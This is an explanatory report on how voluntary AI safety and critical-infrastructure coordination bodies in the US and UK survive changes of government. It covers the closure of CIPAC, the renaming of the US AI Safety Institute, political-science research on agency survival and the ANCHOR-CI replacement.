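# How voluntary AI safety coordination between government and industry survives changes of government

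## What is voluntary safety coordination, and what can a new government change?

In voluntary safety coordination, a government and private companies work together on a shared risk through a standing body. Companies can refuse to join the body, or leave it, without penalty. Such bodies plan for attacks on power grids, pass on warnings about hackers and, since 2023, test AI models for dangerous abilities. Many of them depend on decisions that a new government can reverse, and in 2025 a new US government treated two of them very differently from each other.

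In March of that year the secretary of homeland security, Kristi Noem, closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the legal framework under which companies in water, banking, energy and other sectors had met federal officials since 2006. This did not require a vote in Congress. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) covers eight bodies, including a board on AI safety, and the only reason it gives is that ending them serves the department's "best interest".

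Three months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created to test AI models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the office stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, and continued to make voluntary agreements with AI developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It took a third name in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so "the US center" is the simplest label for it.

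The council ended after companies had used it for 19 years, while the office continued even though it was less than two years old and closely tied to the previous president.

### Three kinds of body

A coordinating council is a group of companies or government agencies from one infrastructure sector. The company council and the agency council plan the sector's security together. The companies organize and govern their own council, according to *Sector Coordinating Councils* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Council members might routinely comment on a draft security plan for their sector or prepare an exercise with officials.

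An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is usually a nonprofit run by its members. In May 1998, President Clinton's government asked each infrastructure sector to create one, and the first appeared in 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. An ISAC's analysts collect reports of threats, work out which ones matter and send warnings to members. Most centers monitor threats around the clock.

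AI safety institutes are newer. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government offices with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Their staff routinely give a model tasks to see, for example, how much it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The European Union's AI Office does similar testing but also regulates the market, so it falls outside the definition used here.

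The three differ in who owns them, and that affects what a government can do to them. An AI safety institute is a government office, and only the companies' participation is voluntary. A council's industry side and most ISACs belong to their members, so a new government can't abolish them, but it can stop meeting with them or funding them.

### Why advice from companies needs a legal umbrella

A US agency that wants joint advice from outsiders must usually comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA). The act generally covers any committee that the president or an agency sets up or controls and that has at least one member from outside the federal government. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), lists the agency's duties. The agency must file a charter before the committee can meet and refile it every two years.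 It must balance the points of view among the committee's members, announce meetings, open them to the public and make the records available. A federal officer must approve each agenda and attend each meeting. Congress imposed these duties because senators feared that private interests were influencing officials out of public view.

Those rules fit security work badly. A water company is unlikely to describe an unrepaired weakness in its pumps at a public meeting. Congress therefore allowed the secretary of homeland security to create advisory committees and exempt them from FACA, provided that the secretary publishes a notice of their purpose and membership. The provision is now in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, and CIPAC was one of these exempt committees. According to a former CISA official writing in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*,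 the exemption let the committee meet privately at short notice, choose members for their expertise, and avoid FACA's public recordkeeping. People could still obtain the records through Freedom of Information Act requests.

The closure of CIPAC removed this exemption but did not abolish the companies' sector councils. Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* reports that CISA said publicly their work would not halt. But without the exemption, FACA leaves room only for groups that exchange facts or give advice as individuals, so the councils could no longer safely give the government a joint recommendation. Within weeks, trade associations for electricity, oil and gas asked two cabinet secretaries to explore alternatives, in a letter that GPA Midstream (2025), a gas industry group, published.

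### Legal footings, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

The weakest basis for coordination is a decision by a secretary or minister, which the same person or a successor can quickly reverse with another signature. CIPAC rested on such a decision, as did the British AI institute. Ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, all without an act of Parliament.

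An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies, and any president can revoke one alone. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to close at least a third of the advisory committees they had created at their own discretion. President Biden revoked that order on January 20, 2021, his first day in office. Revoking an order doesn't always close the offices it led to, though. The US AI Safety Institute came out of Biden's 2023 order on AI. When Trump revoked that order on the first day of his 2025 term, the institute stayed open, and officials still had to decide what to do with it.

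Some bodies also need a charter that a government must renew. Committees under FACA lapse after two years without renewal, and so do the exempt committees of the Department of Homeland Security, unless the secretary extends them in writing. A hostile government can therefore end such a body by letting its charter lapse. Renewal doesn't guarantee another two years either. CISA's archived web page *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)* lists a renewal notice from November 22, 2024, less than four months before the council's closure.

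A contract or grant is somewhat firmer, since it commits the government to another party for a term that may run past an election. The ISAC for state and local governments, MS-ISAC, relied on a cooperative agreement between CISA and the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. The agreement reached what CISA called its "planned end" on September 30, 2025. But the Center reports in its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* that the government had already canceled part of the funding on March 6, and that the Center paid for the affected services itself in the meantime.

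The next level up is the annual appropriation, the money that Congress votes for one fiscal year. A president can't rewrite it alone, but a new majority in Congress can leave the money out of the next budget. The MS-ISAC case suggests that an appropriation paid through an agency's contract protects the recipient little better than the contract itself does.

A statute is the hardest to undo, because undoing it takes another statute. Executive orders can't end a committee that a statute requires. Stuessy and Marchsteiner found that statutes required 58% of the 1,021 committees under FACA in fiscal year 2023, while 3% rested on a presidential directive. Similarly, under Title 6, the secretary of homeland security may reorganize the department after giving Congress 60 days' notice, but may not use that power to abolish a unit that a statute requires.

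A statute that requires an advisory committee mostly protects the committee's existence. Without an approved charter, the committee still can't conduct business. It can also be left without members. On January 20, 2025, the acting secretary of homeland security ended every current membership on the department's advisory committees. A letter of protest that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published warned of delays to activities "required under law".

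The order of these footings is approximate. A contract with a short notice period may be easier to end than an executive order that a new president supports, and many bodies have more than one footing.

### Memoranda and research agreements

AI testing also depends on agreements with individual companies, because the institutes have no power to demand a model. The US institute began by signing a memorandum of understanding with each of Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after release. The memoranda record intentions, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding, so either side could withdraw.

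A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a more formal contract, made under a specific federal statute, for joint research between a government laboratory and an outside partner. According to NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), NIST may contribute staff, facilities and equipment but not money, while the company may contribute any of the four. NIST may protect confidential information for up to five years.

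NIST's model contract, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), lets either side end the agreement on 30 days' written notice, though the parties can change its terms in an appendix. Each side gets 30 days to review the other's publications for trade secrets and unpatented inventions. When the agreement ends, NIST returns or destroys the material the company provided, unless the two agree otherwise. Both may still use the data from their joint work, subject to confidentiality limits. Under these terms, a government that ended a CRADA for AI testing would lose the model but could still use many of the test results.

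NIST itself is the party to the contract and can't transfer it without the company's written consent. Renaming an office inside NIST therefore doesn't change the contract, but moving the work to another department would probably mean asking each company again.

Agreements can also survive on new terms. When NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan.

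### What a government can do short of closure

Closure is the most visible choice and often not the most convenient one. A government, in some cases with Congress, can also:

- Change the name or the mission. Lutnick's 2025 statement did both. It directed the US center toward "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and gave it the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.
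- Replace the leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the US center and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).
- Cut the money. The loss of federal funds pushed MS-ISAC toward charging its members fees.
- Move the reporting line. In October 2026 the administration planned to have three senior officials of the US center report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from the news site The Information.
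- Stop publication. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the US center no longer released its reports on AI systems.
- Let a legal protection lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share threat information. Congress let it expire on October 1, 2025, during a fight over a government shutdown, according to Particle.news' *Cyber Information-Sharing Law Expires as Federal Backing for MS‑ISAC Ends*.

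Three of these examples date from 2026, when the president had not changed. A new government could use the same tools, but these examples were not caused by a change of government, which here means only the replacement of one president, prime minister or ruling party by another. Not every item on the list is hostile. Some people quoted in the Associated Press story thought that moving the US center closer to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings.

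### Five things to track

Since a government can use these tools separately, the question of whether a body "survived" rarely has one answer. Five things need checking in each case:

1. Legal existence: does the body, or a named successor, still have a legal basis?
2. Money: how much does it have, from whom, and until when?
3. People: are the leaders and the skilled staff still there?
4. Agreements with companies: do they remain in force, and on what terms?
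5. Technical output: does the body still run tests, send warnings or write plans, and does it publish any of it?

The last three make up most of technical continuity, which means that a body's test methods, data, skilled staff, working agreements and publications survive, whatever happens to its name or legal form.

The US center in November 2026 shows that the five can change in different ways. It still existed, under its third name, and had $10 million a year, the same figure that Araujo and colleagues gave for 2024. Judged only on those two facts, it would have seemed stable. But it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing, while it had announced agreements with five AI companies, up from two in 2024.

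### The transitions in brief

- January 2001, Clinton to Bush. The ISACs were still new, and Moteff (2001), in *Critical Infrastructures*, was describing the "early implementation" of Clinton's 1998 directive five months after Bush took office. Bush's government restructured the policy, most heavily after the attacks of September 11, as a later *Critical Infrastructures* from the Congressional Research Service sets out.
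- January 2009, Bush to Obama. CIPAC, then less than three years old, carried over. The Obama administration later gave it a new policy basis, with a presidential directive and a national plan in 2013.
- January 2017, Obama to Trump. The councils continued, and in December 2020 the government's page on *Critical Infrastructure Sector Partnerships* still tied CIPAC to the 2013 plan.
- January 2021, Trump to Biden. The councils carried over again, and Biden's government renewed the CIPAC charter in 2024.
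- July 2024, Conservatives to Labour in the United Kingdom. The AI Safety Institute was eight months old and stayed open. That October, Araujo and colleagues listed its funding as £100 million until 2030.
- January 2025, Biden to Trump. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its advisory committee members on the first day and closed CIPAC in March. The Commerce Department renamed the AI institute in June, and federal money for MS-ISAC ended in September.

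CIPAC's weak footing never changed. Three incoming governments, including Trump's first administration, could have closed it with a signature but didn't. The weak footing explains why CIPAC was so easy to close in 2025, but not why it was closed then.

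## What does research say about which government bodies survive?

CIPAC survived three changes of president, but one case can't show whether that was normal or lucky. Political scientists have recorded when hundreds of US agencies were created and when they ended, which gives a rough idea of an agency's usual risk of ending and what raises it.

Research counting how many government agencies survive began with Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* Kaufman found that only 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Reason's *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, a review from the time, took the book's answer to be yes.

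Kaufman's method favored that answer because it missed agencies that opened and closed between his two lists, such as one that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) avoided this problem by tracking agencies from their creation. It used the *United States Government Manual* to list 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them (59%, although the article prints 62%) had ended by the close of 1997.

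### The hazard rate

A figure like 59% combines agencies that were followed for 50 years with agencies that were followed for only two. Researchers therefore use the hazard rate, the chance that a body that exists at the start of a given year ends during that year. Multiplying together the chances of surviving each year gives the chance of surviving several years.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose a body runs a 3% risk of ending in an ordinary year and a 15% risk in a year when the party in power changes. Over eight years with two changes of party, it has to get through six ordinary years and two dangerous ones:

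0.97⁶ × 0.85² ≈ 0.60

So it has about a 60% chance of lasting. If the risk in the turnover years falls to 5%, the answer becomes:

0.97⁶ × 0.95² ≈ 0.75

If a founder instead removed all the ordinary risk but left the turnover risk at 15%, the body's chance of surviving would be only 72%. With these numbers, protecting the body in the two turnover years improves its chances more than removing all risk in the other six.

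### Party turnover

Lewis used a Cox model to estimate how political turnover affects an agency's hazard of termination. This statistical method estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard, without assuming in advance how the hazard changes with the agency's age. The hazard was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president at the agency's creation. It was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, since an agency then has fewer defenders with a veto. A change of majority in the House of Representatives mattered little by itself.

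Government bodies were most at risk when they were created under one party's full control and later operated under the other's. Lewis estimates that this raised their risk of being terminated by 236%. He got this figure by adding the separate effects, but a Cox model multiplies them, so the increase would be larger.

In the invented example, a 67% increase raises a 3% yearly risk to 5%, and a 236% increase raises it to about 10%. But Lewis's extra risk lasts as long as the unfriendly president is in office. A body that faces a 3% risk for four years and a 5% risk for another four has a 72% chance of surviving all eight. A new administration, whatever its party, seemed to add a little more risk, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

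*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) finds a similar pattern in government programs. Congress often restructures or ends them, and is most likely to do so when its partisan makeup differs a lot from that of the Congress that enacted them.

Parties also close government bodies that they created themselves. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed 63 bodies created in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 1933 to 1936. Only 16 were left by 2007. A Democratic president and Congress had abolished 83% of the bodies that closed. Some were relief agencies for an emergency that had passed. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years and never operated under a Republican president or Congress.

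### Statutes, location and age

Kaufman found no difference in survival between agencies created by statute and those created by executive action, but Lewis found that, at any given age, those created by statute were about half as likely to end. If a statute halved both risks in the invented example, the chance of surviving the eight years would rise from 60% to 78%.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, divided agencies by origin more finely, using a cleaned version of the same data with 398 agencies. They estimated that agencies founded by statute had roughly a third of the termination risk of agencies founded by executive order. Agencies founded by a department's own order had about two thirds of the risk of those founded by executive order, though this difference is only borderline statistically significant. It is still relevant here because CIPAC rested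 on a department's decision.

Boin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of legal origin, but this probably doesn't contradict Lewis's result. In their fullest model, bodies created by executive or departmental order had about double the risk of termination, similar to Lewis's estimate. Only eight of their 63 bodies were created that way, so the margin of error is wide enough to include no effect.

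A harder problem is that Congress may choose to write into law the bodies that already have support in both parties. Those would probably last longer even without a statute, so the halved risk is better read as an upper estimate of the statute's own effect.

The evidence on location is shakier, and too dependent on how location is coded to be a good basis for design. Boin and colleagues summarize a 2003 book in which Lewis reported that agencies lasted longer if they stood outside the existing departments and had leaders with fixed terms. Among the New Deal bodies, distance from the president hurt survival for about the first four years and helped it afterward. Being led by a board or commission had the same effect, with the switch after about six and a half years. But when the researchers coded location differently, the effect of location reversed, and insulation from the president helped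 early and hurt after about 14 years.

The same study found no clear effect from sunset clauses, which set a date for a body to end, and some organizations outlived their end dates. The researchers concluded that founders should design organizations that can adapt, but they had not measured adaptation, so this is more a suggestion than a finding.

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that agencies become safer as they age because they gather allies. Theories of agency design implied instead that the danger grows with age, because founders protect an agency well when they create it but their coalition later breaks up.

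Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third account. Politicians learn about an agency mainly from its occasional failures, and closing it is expensive and hard to reverse, so at first they wait. As failures come in, they close the agencies that look bad, and the survivors mostly have good records. The risk of closure should therefore start low, rise and then fall. The data fit that shape, but it is uncertain when the risk peaks. The paper's abstract says five years, while its conclusion says 12.

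They also found that governments ended fewer agencies when the budget deficit was large, even though closing agencies is usually described as a way to save money. This fits their argument, because severance pay and transferring programs cost money before the closure saves any.

### What counts as a death

These results depend on how researchers define the end of an agency. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Boin and colleagues counted mergers and splits as deaths, but an agency could change its name and some of its functions and still count as surviving.

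For example, the National Archives moved into another agency in 1949, with a new name and new responsibilities. Lewis's data list it as a new agency after the move, but Boin and colleagues count it as the same one because it kept its leader, building and staff.

Technical work can continue after an agency is abolished, as the fates of two science agencies that the Republican Congress targeted in 1995 show. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary of Lewis's study, lists the Biological Service among the dead agencies despite this transfer.

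The opposite error is to count an inactive body as a survivor. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that budget cuts can leave an agency effectively dead, but they exclude such cases, arguing that they are rare and often lead to formal closure. By that rule, the US center counted as a survivor in November 2026, even though it had no permanent director or new publications.

Greasley and Hanretty (2016) distinguish the end of an agency from the end of a policy. Carpenter and Lewis note that the federal government often closes an agency but rarely drops the commitment behind it, which passes to another office. Voluntary coordination is more vulnerable because no one has to take over meetings or tests that no law requires.

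### The advisory committees that ended in 2025

The datasets used by Lewis and by Carpenter and Lewis exclude advisory committees, the bodies most similar to the coordinating councils. The survival of these committees was tested on a large scale in 2025.

The Trump administration eliminated about 160 federal advisory committees, roughly 15% of the total, in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. The figures come from a government database. Six boards closed during the part of that fiscal year when Biden was still president, and the article's wording leaves it unclear whether the 160 includes them. Since 1997, an average of 39 out of about 1,000 committees had closed each year, or about 4%.

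Those two rates happen to be close to the invented 3% and 15%, but a change of party can't explain the jump by itself. The long-run average already includes the turnovers of 2001, 2009, 2017 and 2021, and Bloomberg Law describes the 2025 closures as by far the largest purge on record. Trump's first term also began with a change of party, and he wanted deep cuts then too, trying to cap the number of committees at 350, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), but the resulting cuts were much smaller.

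Legal origin mattered here again, because Congress had created more than 580 of the committees and this protected many of them. If every committee closed in 2025 was one that Congress had not created, about a third of that group closed that year.

Support from inside the government offered limited protection. In almost a third of the cases, the White House closed a committee that its own agency had recommended keeping. The Transportation Department, for example, wanted to continue a board on the dangers of lithium ion batteries in aircraft, but lost it in April. Saving money was not a convincing reason for the closures either. The Agriculture Department cited financial constraints when it ended a fruit and vegetable committee that had cost $81,000 in the previous fiscal year. Committees this cheap lack the protection that shutdown costs may give a large agency.

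Departments varied widely in how many committees they disbanded. According to a *Nature* analysis in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, the Department of Health and Human Services disbanded 77 in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, after ending two in fiscal year 2024. NASA disbanded more than half of its boards. The Department of Commerce ended 14 committees on February 28, saying they had fulfilled their purposes, and three months later it kept the AI institute.

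Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports another total, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that counted 150 committees that ended in 2025 at science agencies alone. The White House told the reporters that the dissolved committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective."

These counts have the same weakness as the agency studies. They give equal weight to a 58-year-old State Department council on overseas schools and a committee on long COVID that never met. NASA says it merged several committees into one. The National Institutes of Health dissolved more than two dozen boards, many of which reviewed grant applications, and gave much of the work to temporary panels. The reviews continued, but without the legal guarantees of openness and balanced membership. About a dozen Homeland Security boards had no members left but were still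 counted as surviving.

Reopening a committee takes longer than closing one. Glen Staszewski, an administrative law professor, told Bloomberg Law that a future president could in theory rebuild the system, but that the law's requirements for new committees would make this slow.

### How well the findings fit voluntary bodies

None of these studies covers quite the right population. Lewis left out research institutions and any office too small to be listed in the government manual, so an office the size of the US center might not have qualified. ISACs are mostly private nonprofits. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organizations die and found the highest average death rates in the US federal government, followed by private firms and then nonprofits. That is mildly encouraging for ISACs, but the nonprofit category also includes charities and clubs that have little in common with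 them.

The statistical work is also mostly American. A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament doesn't face the divided government that protected agencies in Lewis's data. None of these models includes a risk specific to voluntary bodies, which is that companies may leave even if the government wants to continue.

In 2025 the US government ended CIPAC and kept the AI institute, the opposite of what the research would suggest. CIPAC was created in 2006 under a Republican president, so by Lewis's measure Trump was a friendly president. At 19 years old, it was also well past the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found the greatest risk of closure. The much younger AI institute was created under a Democratic president and now faced a Republican one whose party also controlled Congress. On party and age, it was the likelier of the two to close. Two cases can't overturn a pattern drawn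 from hundreds, and neither body belongs to the population the researchers studied. Legal origin doesn't explain the outcome either, since no statute required the government to keep either body.

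## Why were the infrastructure councils shut after 19 years, and what replaced them?

Judging by its age and the party that created it, CIPAC looked safe in 2025, and it was widely praised by the companies that used it. Two days after the Department of Homeland Security announced CIPAC's closure, officials at CISA, which ran it, told members they hoped to get the same powers back under another name. The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, took almost 16 months. It has the same legal basis, private meetings and two-year term, but it gives the government much more say over which companies take part.

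### How the paired councils worked

Private companies owned an estimated 85% of the country's critical infrastructure, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), the notice that founded CIPAC. The department needed those companies to describe their weak points, but many held back because they feared the information would become public.

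The open-meetings law, FACA, made this worse. An agency had to give 15 days' notice before closing an advisory meeting to the public, which is too long to wait in an emergency. The law has exceptions, but an agency that relied on them risked losing in court.

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 let the secretary exempt the department's advisory committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The department declined to use this power for more than three years, partly out of respect for open government, even though its own advisers urged it to. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Meeting Minutes for April 11, 2006 Meeting* (2006) describe the council's recommendations as the basis for CIPAC, which Secretary Michael Chertoff established in March 2006.

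The founding notice covered 15 sectors, with two councils for each. The sector coordinating council was for companies and could also include trade associations. The government coordinating council was for federal, state, local and tribal agencies, and the department chaired it jointly with the federal agency responsible for that sector.

The exemption covered CIPAC meetings, where members of the two councils met together. Companies meeting alone were outside CIPAC and didn't need it. CIPAC could also bring together one representative from each sector to discuss cross-sector problems, such as a power failure that stops water pumps. It could recommend policy but not make it. Companies paid their own costs. The first council leaders ranged from FedEx and DuPont to the Greenville Water System.

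Some councils did much more than others. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in 2006 that the councils were generally representative of their sectors, but that how active they were depended partly on how mature they were. Councils formed more easily where companies and agencies had worked well together before. In 2022, a panel of industry advisers to CISA still saw "variation in the collective capability of each sector", according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security research institute.

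### How CIPAC got through three changes of president

CIPAC's charter lasted only two years at a time, so secretaries of both parties had to renew it several times. The Department of Homeland Security's *Membership Update* (2010) shows that the council was still operating a year after Obama took office. The Federal Register's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) dates the last two charters to November 2022 and September 2024, and notes that secretaries had exempted CIPAC from FACA since it was created.

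There is less evidence about the 2017 and 2021 transitions. CIPAC was running before and after both, but that doesn't show whether anyone considered closing it.

CIPAC closed about 18 months before its last charter was due to expire in September 2026, so the charter's expiry did not cause the closure.

### The closure, step by step

The closure took about seven weeks. On January 20, 2025, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees in a memo that cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. On February 19, President Trump signed an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy, which directed senior officials to identify unnecessary government bodies and advisory committees that should close.

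The department responded on March 12 with its list of eight. The list included CIPAC, the AI Safety and Security Board, panels on academic partnerships, tribal affairs, science and technology, cyber investigations and data privacy, and an exchange program for public and private analysts.

CIPAC was an odd fit for this list because the other panels mostly advised the department on one subject each, while CIPAC provided legal cover for councils in every infrastructure sector and for several other federal agencies. The department had also exempted CIPAC from the duties of the advisory committee law, but still ended it as a "discretionary federal advisory committee" in the purge of advisory committees.

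Hogan Lovells reports that CISA held a call with CIPAC members on March 14 and outlined a plan to "get the same authorities through some other name". This suggests that CISA, the agency closest to the councils, had not wanted them to lose their legal protection.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

The AI board on the same list had existed for less than 11 months. President Biden called for it in his 2023 order on AI, and the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) announced it in April 2024. It was also established under section 871 and exempt from FACA.

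The board was to have up to 35 members from companies, universities and government, who would advise the secretary on the use of AI in infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. It was purely advisory, unlike the US center, which was a testing body. The secretary chaired it, appointed its members and could dismiss them at will.

By March 2025 Trump had revoked the order behind the board, and Huffman had dismissed its members. The board's only remaining basis was a secretary's decision under section 871, which a new secretary could undo. The US AI Safety Institute came out of the same Biden order but stayed open, possibly because it had its own staff and tests, while the board had little beyond its members.

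### What stopped and what carried on

The companies' own councils survived because the government didn't own them, but how much they would tell the government changed. CISA still listed the councils on its website in July 2025, and by January 2026 the department had briefed the sector coordinating councils on a planned replacement.

A former homeland security official explained the problem in CyberScoop's January 2026 story *Sources*. A company that finds an intruder in its network can report it directly to an agency, and the 2015 sharing law was meant to protect such "one to one" conversations. CIPAC was for "one-to-many" conversations, in which a company spoke to several agencies and other companies at once. Chief executives had counted on its protections when they spoke openly in those meetings.

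Several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. The oil and natural gas sector, for example, stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until the department could restore legal protections, FDD reports.

It's hard to tell how much harm this did. These accounts describe lost conversations rather than an attack the councils would have prevented, and many come from people who wanted the councils back.

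### What industry built for itself

In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy formed a partial substitute, a nonprofit called the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). According to a summary by CyberMaterial, the alliance grew out of an executive working group that had advised both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. Its founders therefore already had some working relationships to build on.

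The Alliance set itself four tasks for its first 18 months:

1. Study technologies that many sectors depend on, such as GPS satellites and undersea cables.
2. Write procedures for an emergency that hits several kinds of infrastructure at once.
3. Share more information with the government to help it counter foreign attackers.
4. Advise policymakers on laws and regulations.

The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure was also working with CISA to extend the agency's incident response playbooks across sectors. By the end of September it had brought in more members and chief executives, according to its press release (Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, 2026). In November it urged chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test their recovery plans (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

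The Center for Cross-Sector Coordination, another industry-led nonprofit, is also open to technology suppliers, universities and government agencies. Its co-founder and executive director, Kelly Rae Murray, used to lead CISA's chemical security office, so some of the expertise the government built is still in use outside it.

A new president can't close either group, and both can advise the government on their own initiative without coming under FACA. But Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, warned that industry groups without federal oversight lack the government intelligence and antitrust immunity that used to support this work. The Alliance also wanted members with resources to contribute, and a small water utility may have few, though it can be as exposed to attack as a bank.

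### ANCHOR-CI compared with CIPAC

On July 1, 2026, the department published the notice creating the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its councils give "group advice and recommendations" to the secretary through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the notice, *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). Companies can again give joint advice, which they could not safely do after March 2025.

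There are four kinds of council, which Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes:

- Sector councils keep the old pairs of company and government councils.
- Cross-sector councils deal with threats and dependencies that affect several sectors.
- Industry councils are for industries that span several sectors or fit none of them.
- Regional councils deal with risks in one part of the country.

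Most of the framework is familiar:

| | CIPAC | ANCHOR-CI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 871 | Section 871 |
| Open-meetings law (FACA) | Exempt | Exempt |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable |
| Meeting agendas | Published where security allowed | CISA must post them |
| Councils | Sector pairs, plus a few cross-sector and regional bodies | Sector pairs, plus cross-sector, industry and regional councils |
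| Company members | Chosen by each sector's companies | Approved by CISA, which can add others |

CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* wrongly presents the exemption from public transparency laws, in the second row, as a key difference between the two bodies. The 2006 notice exempted CIPAC from FACA under the same section and for much the same reason, the sensitivity of the subject. The former official in CyberScoop's January story said that CIPAC's conversations were "closed by default" and that ANCHOR-CI would probably have more freedom to open meetings or release transcripts. But ANCHOR-CI's council meetings are also closed, according to AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure*.

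The industry councils are a more substantial change. Murray points out in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers, data center operators and commercial space companies serve many sectors but had no natural place in the old structure.

The regional councils reflect the administration's view that states and localities should take on more security work. This worries infrastructure operators who doubt that local governments can handle skilled hackers. Another problem is that a company with sites all over the country can't send people to every regional council.

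ANCHOR-CI's first term ends around July 2028, four months before the next presidential election. Unless the secretary at that time extends it, it will expire before the next government takes office.

### Who chooses the members

Each sector's companies decided who sat on their council under CIPAC, but CISA's director has the final say under ANCHOR-CI. Murray writes that CISA also approves the councils themselves, their leaders and their outside experts. Edwards still describes the sector coordinating councils as "self-organized and self-governed". Both descriptions can be accurate if companies nominate their own members and CISA then accepts or rejects them.

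The case for the change is reasonable. FDD argues that CISA could bring people together faster in a crisis than an industry can by consensus. CISA could also ensure the councils include the companies whose failure would do the most damage, as the advisers of 2022 had wanted.

The counterargument is that companies speak frankly in councils they control. Murray worries about this, but she heads an industry-led nonprofit that does similar work, so she has a stake in the answer.

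The new rule also makes the company side more dependent on whoever is in office. In 2025 the government could take away the councils' legal protection but could not remove their members. Under ANCHOR-CI, a future CISA director who disliked a council could refuse its nominees, or fill it with others, without closing it. Much will depend on the bylaws, because the notice, according to Murray, leaves out many of the rules on governance, ethics, membership lists and records that CIPAC's charter used to contain.

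### The dispute over liability

Companies' main complaint about ANCHOR-CI is that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) calls those protections one of the old council's most important features. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that legal exposure often keeps companies from sharing information about sensitive incidents. FDD, however, writes that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

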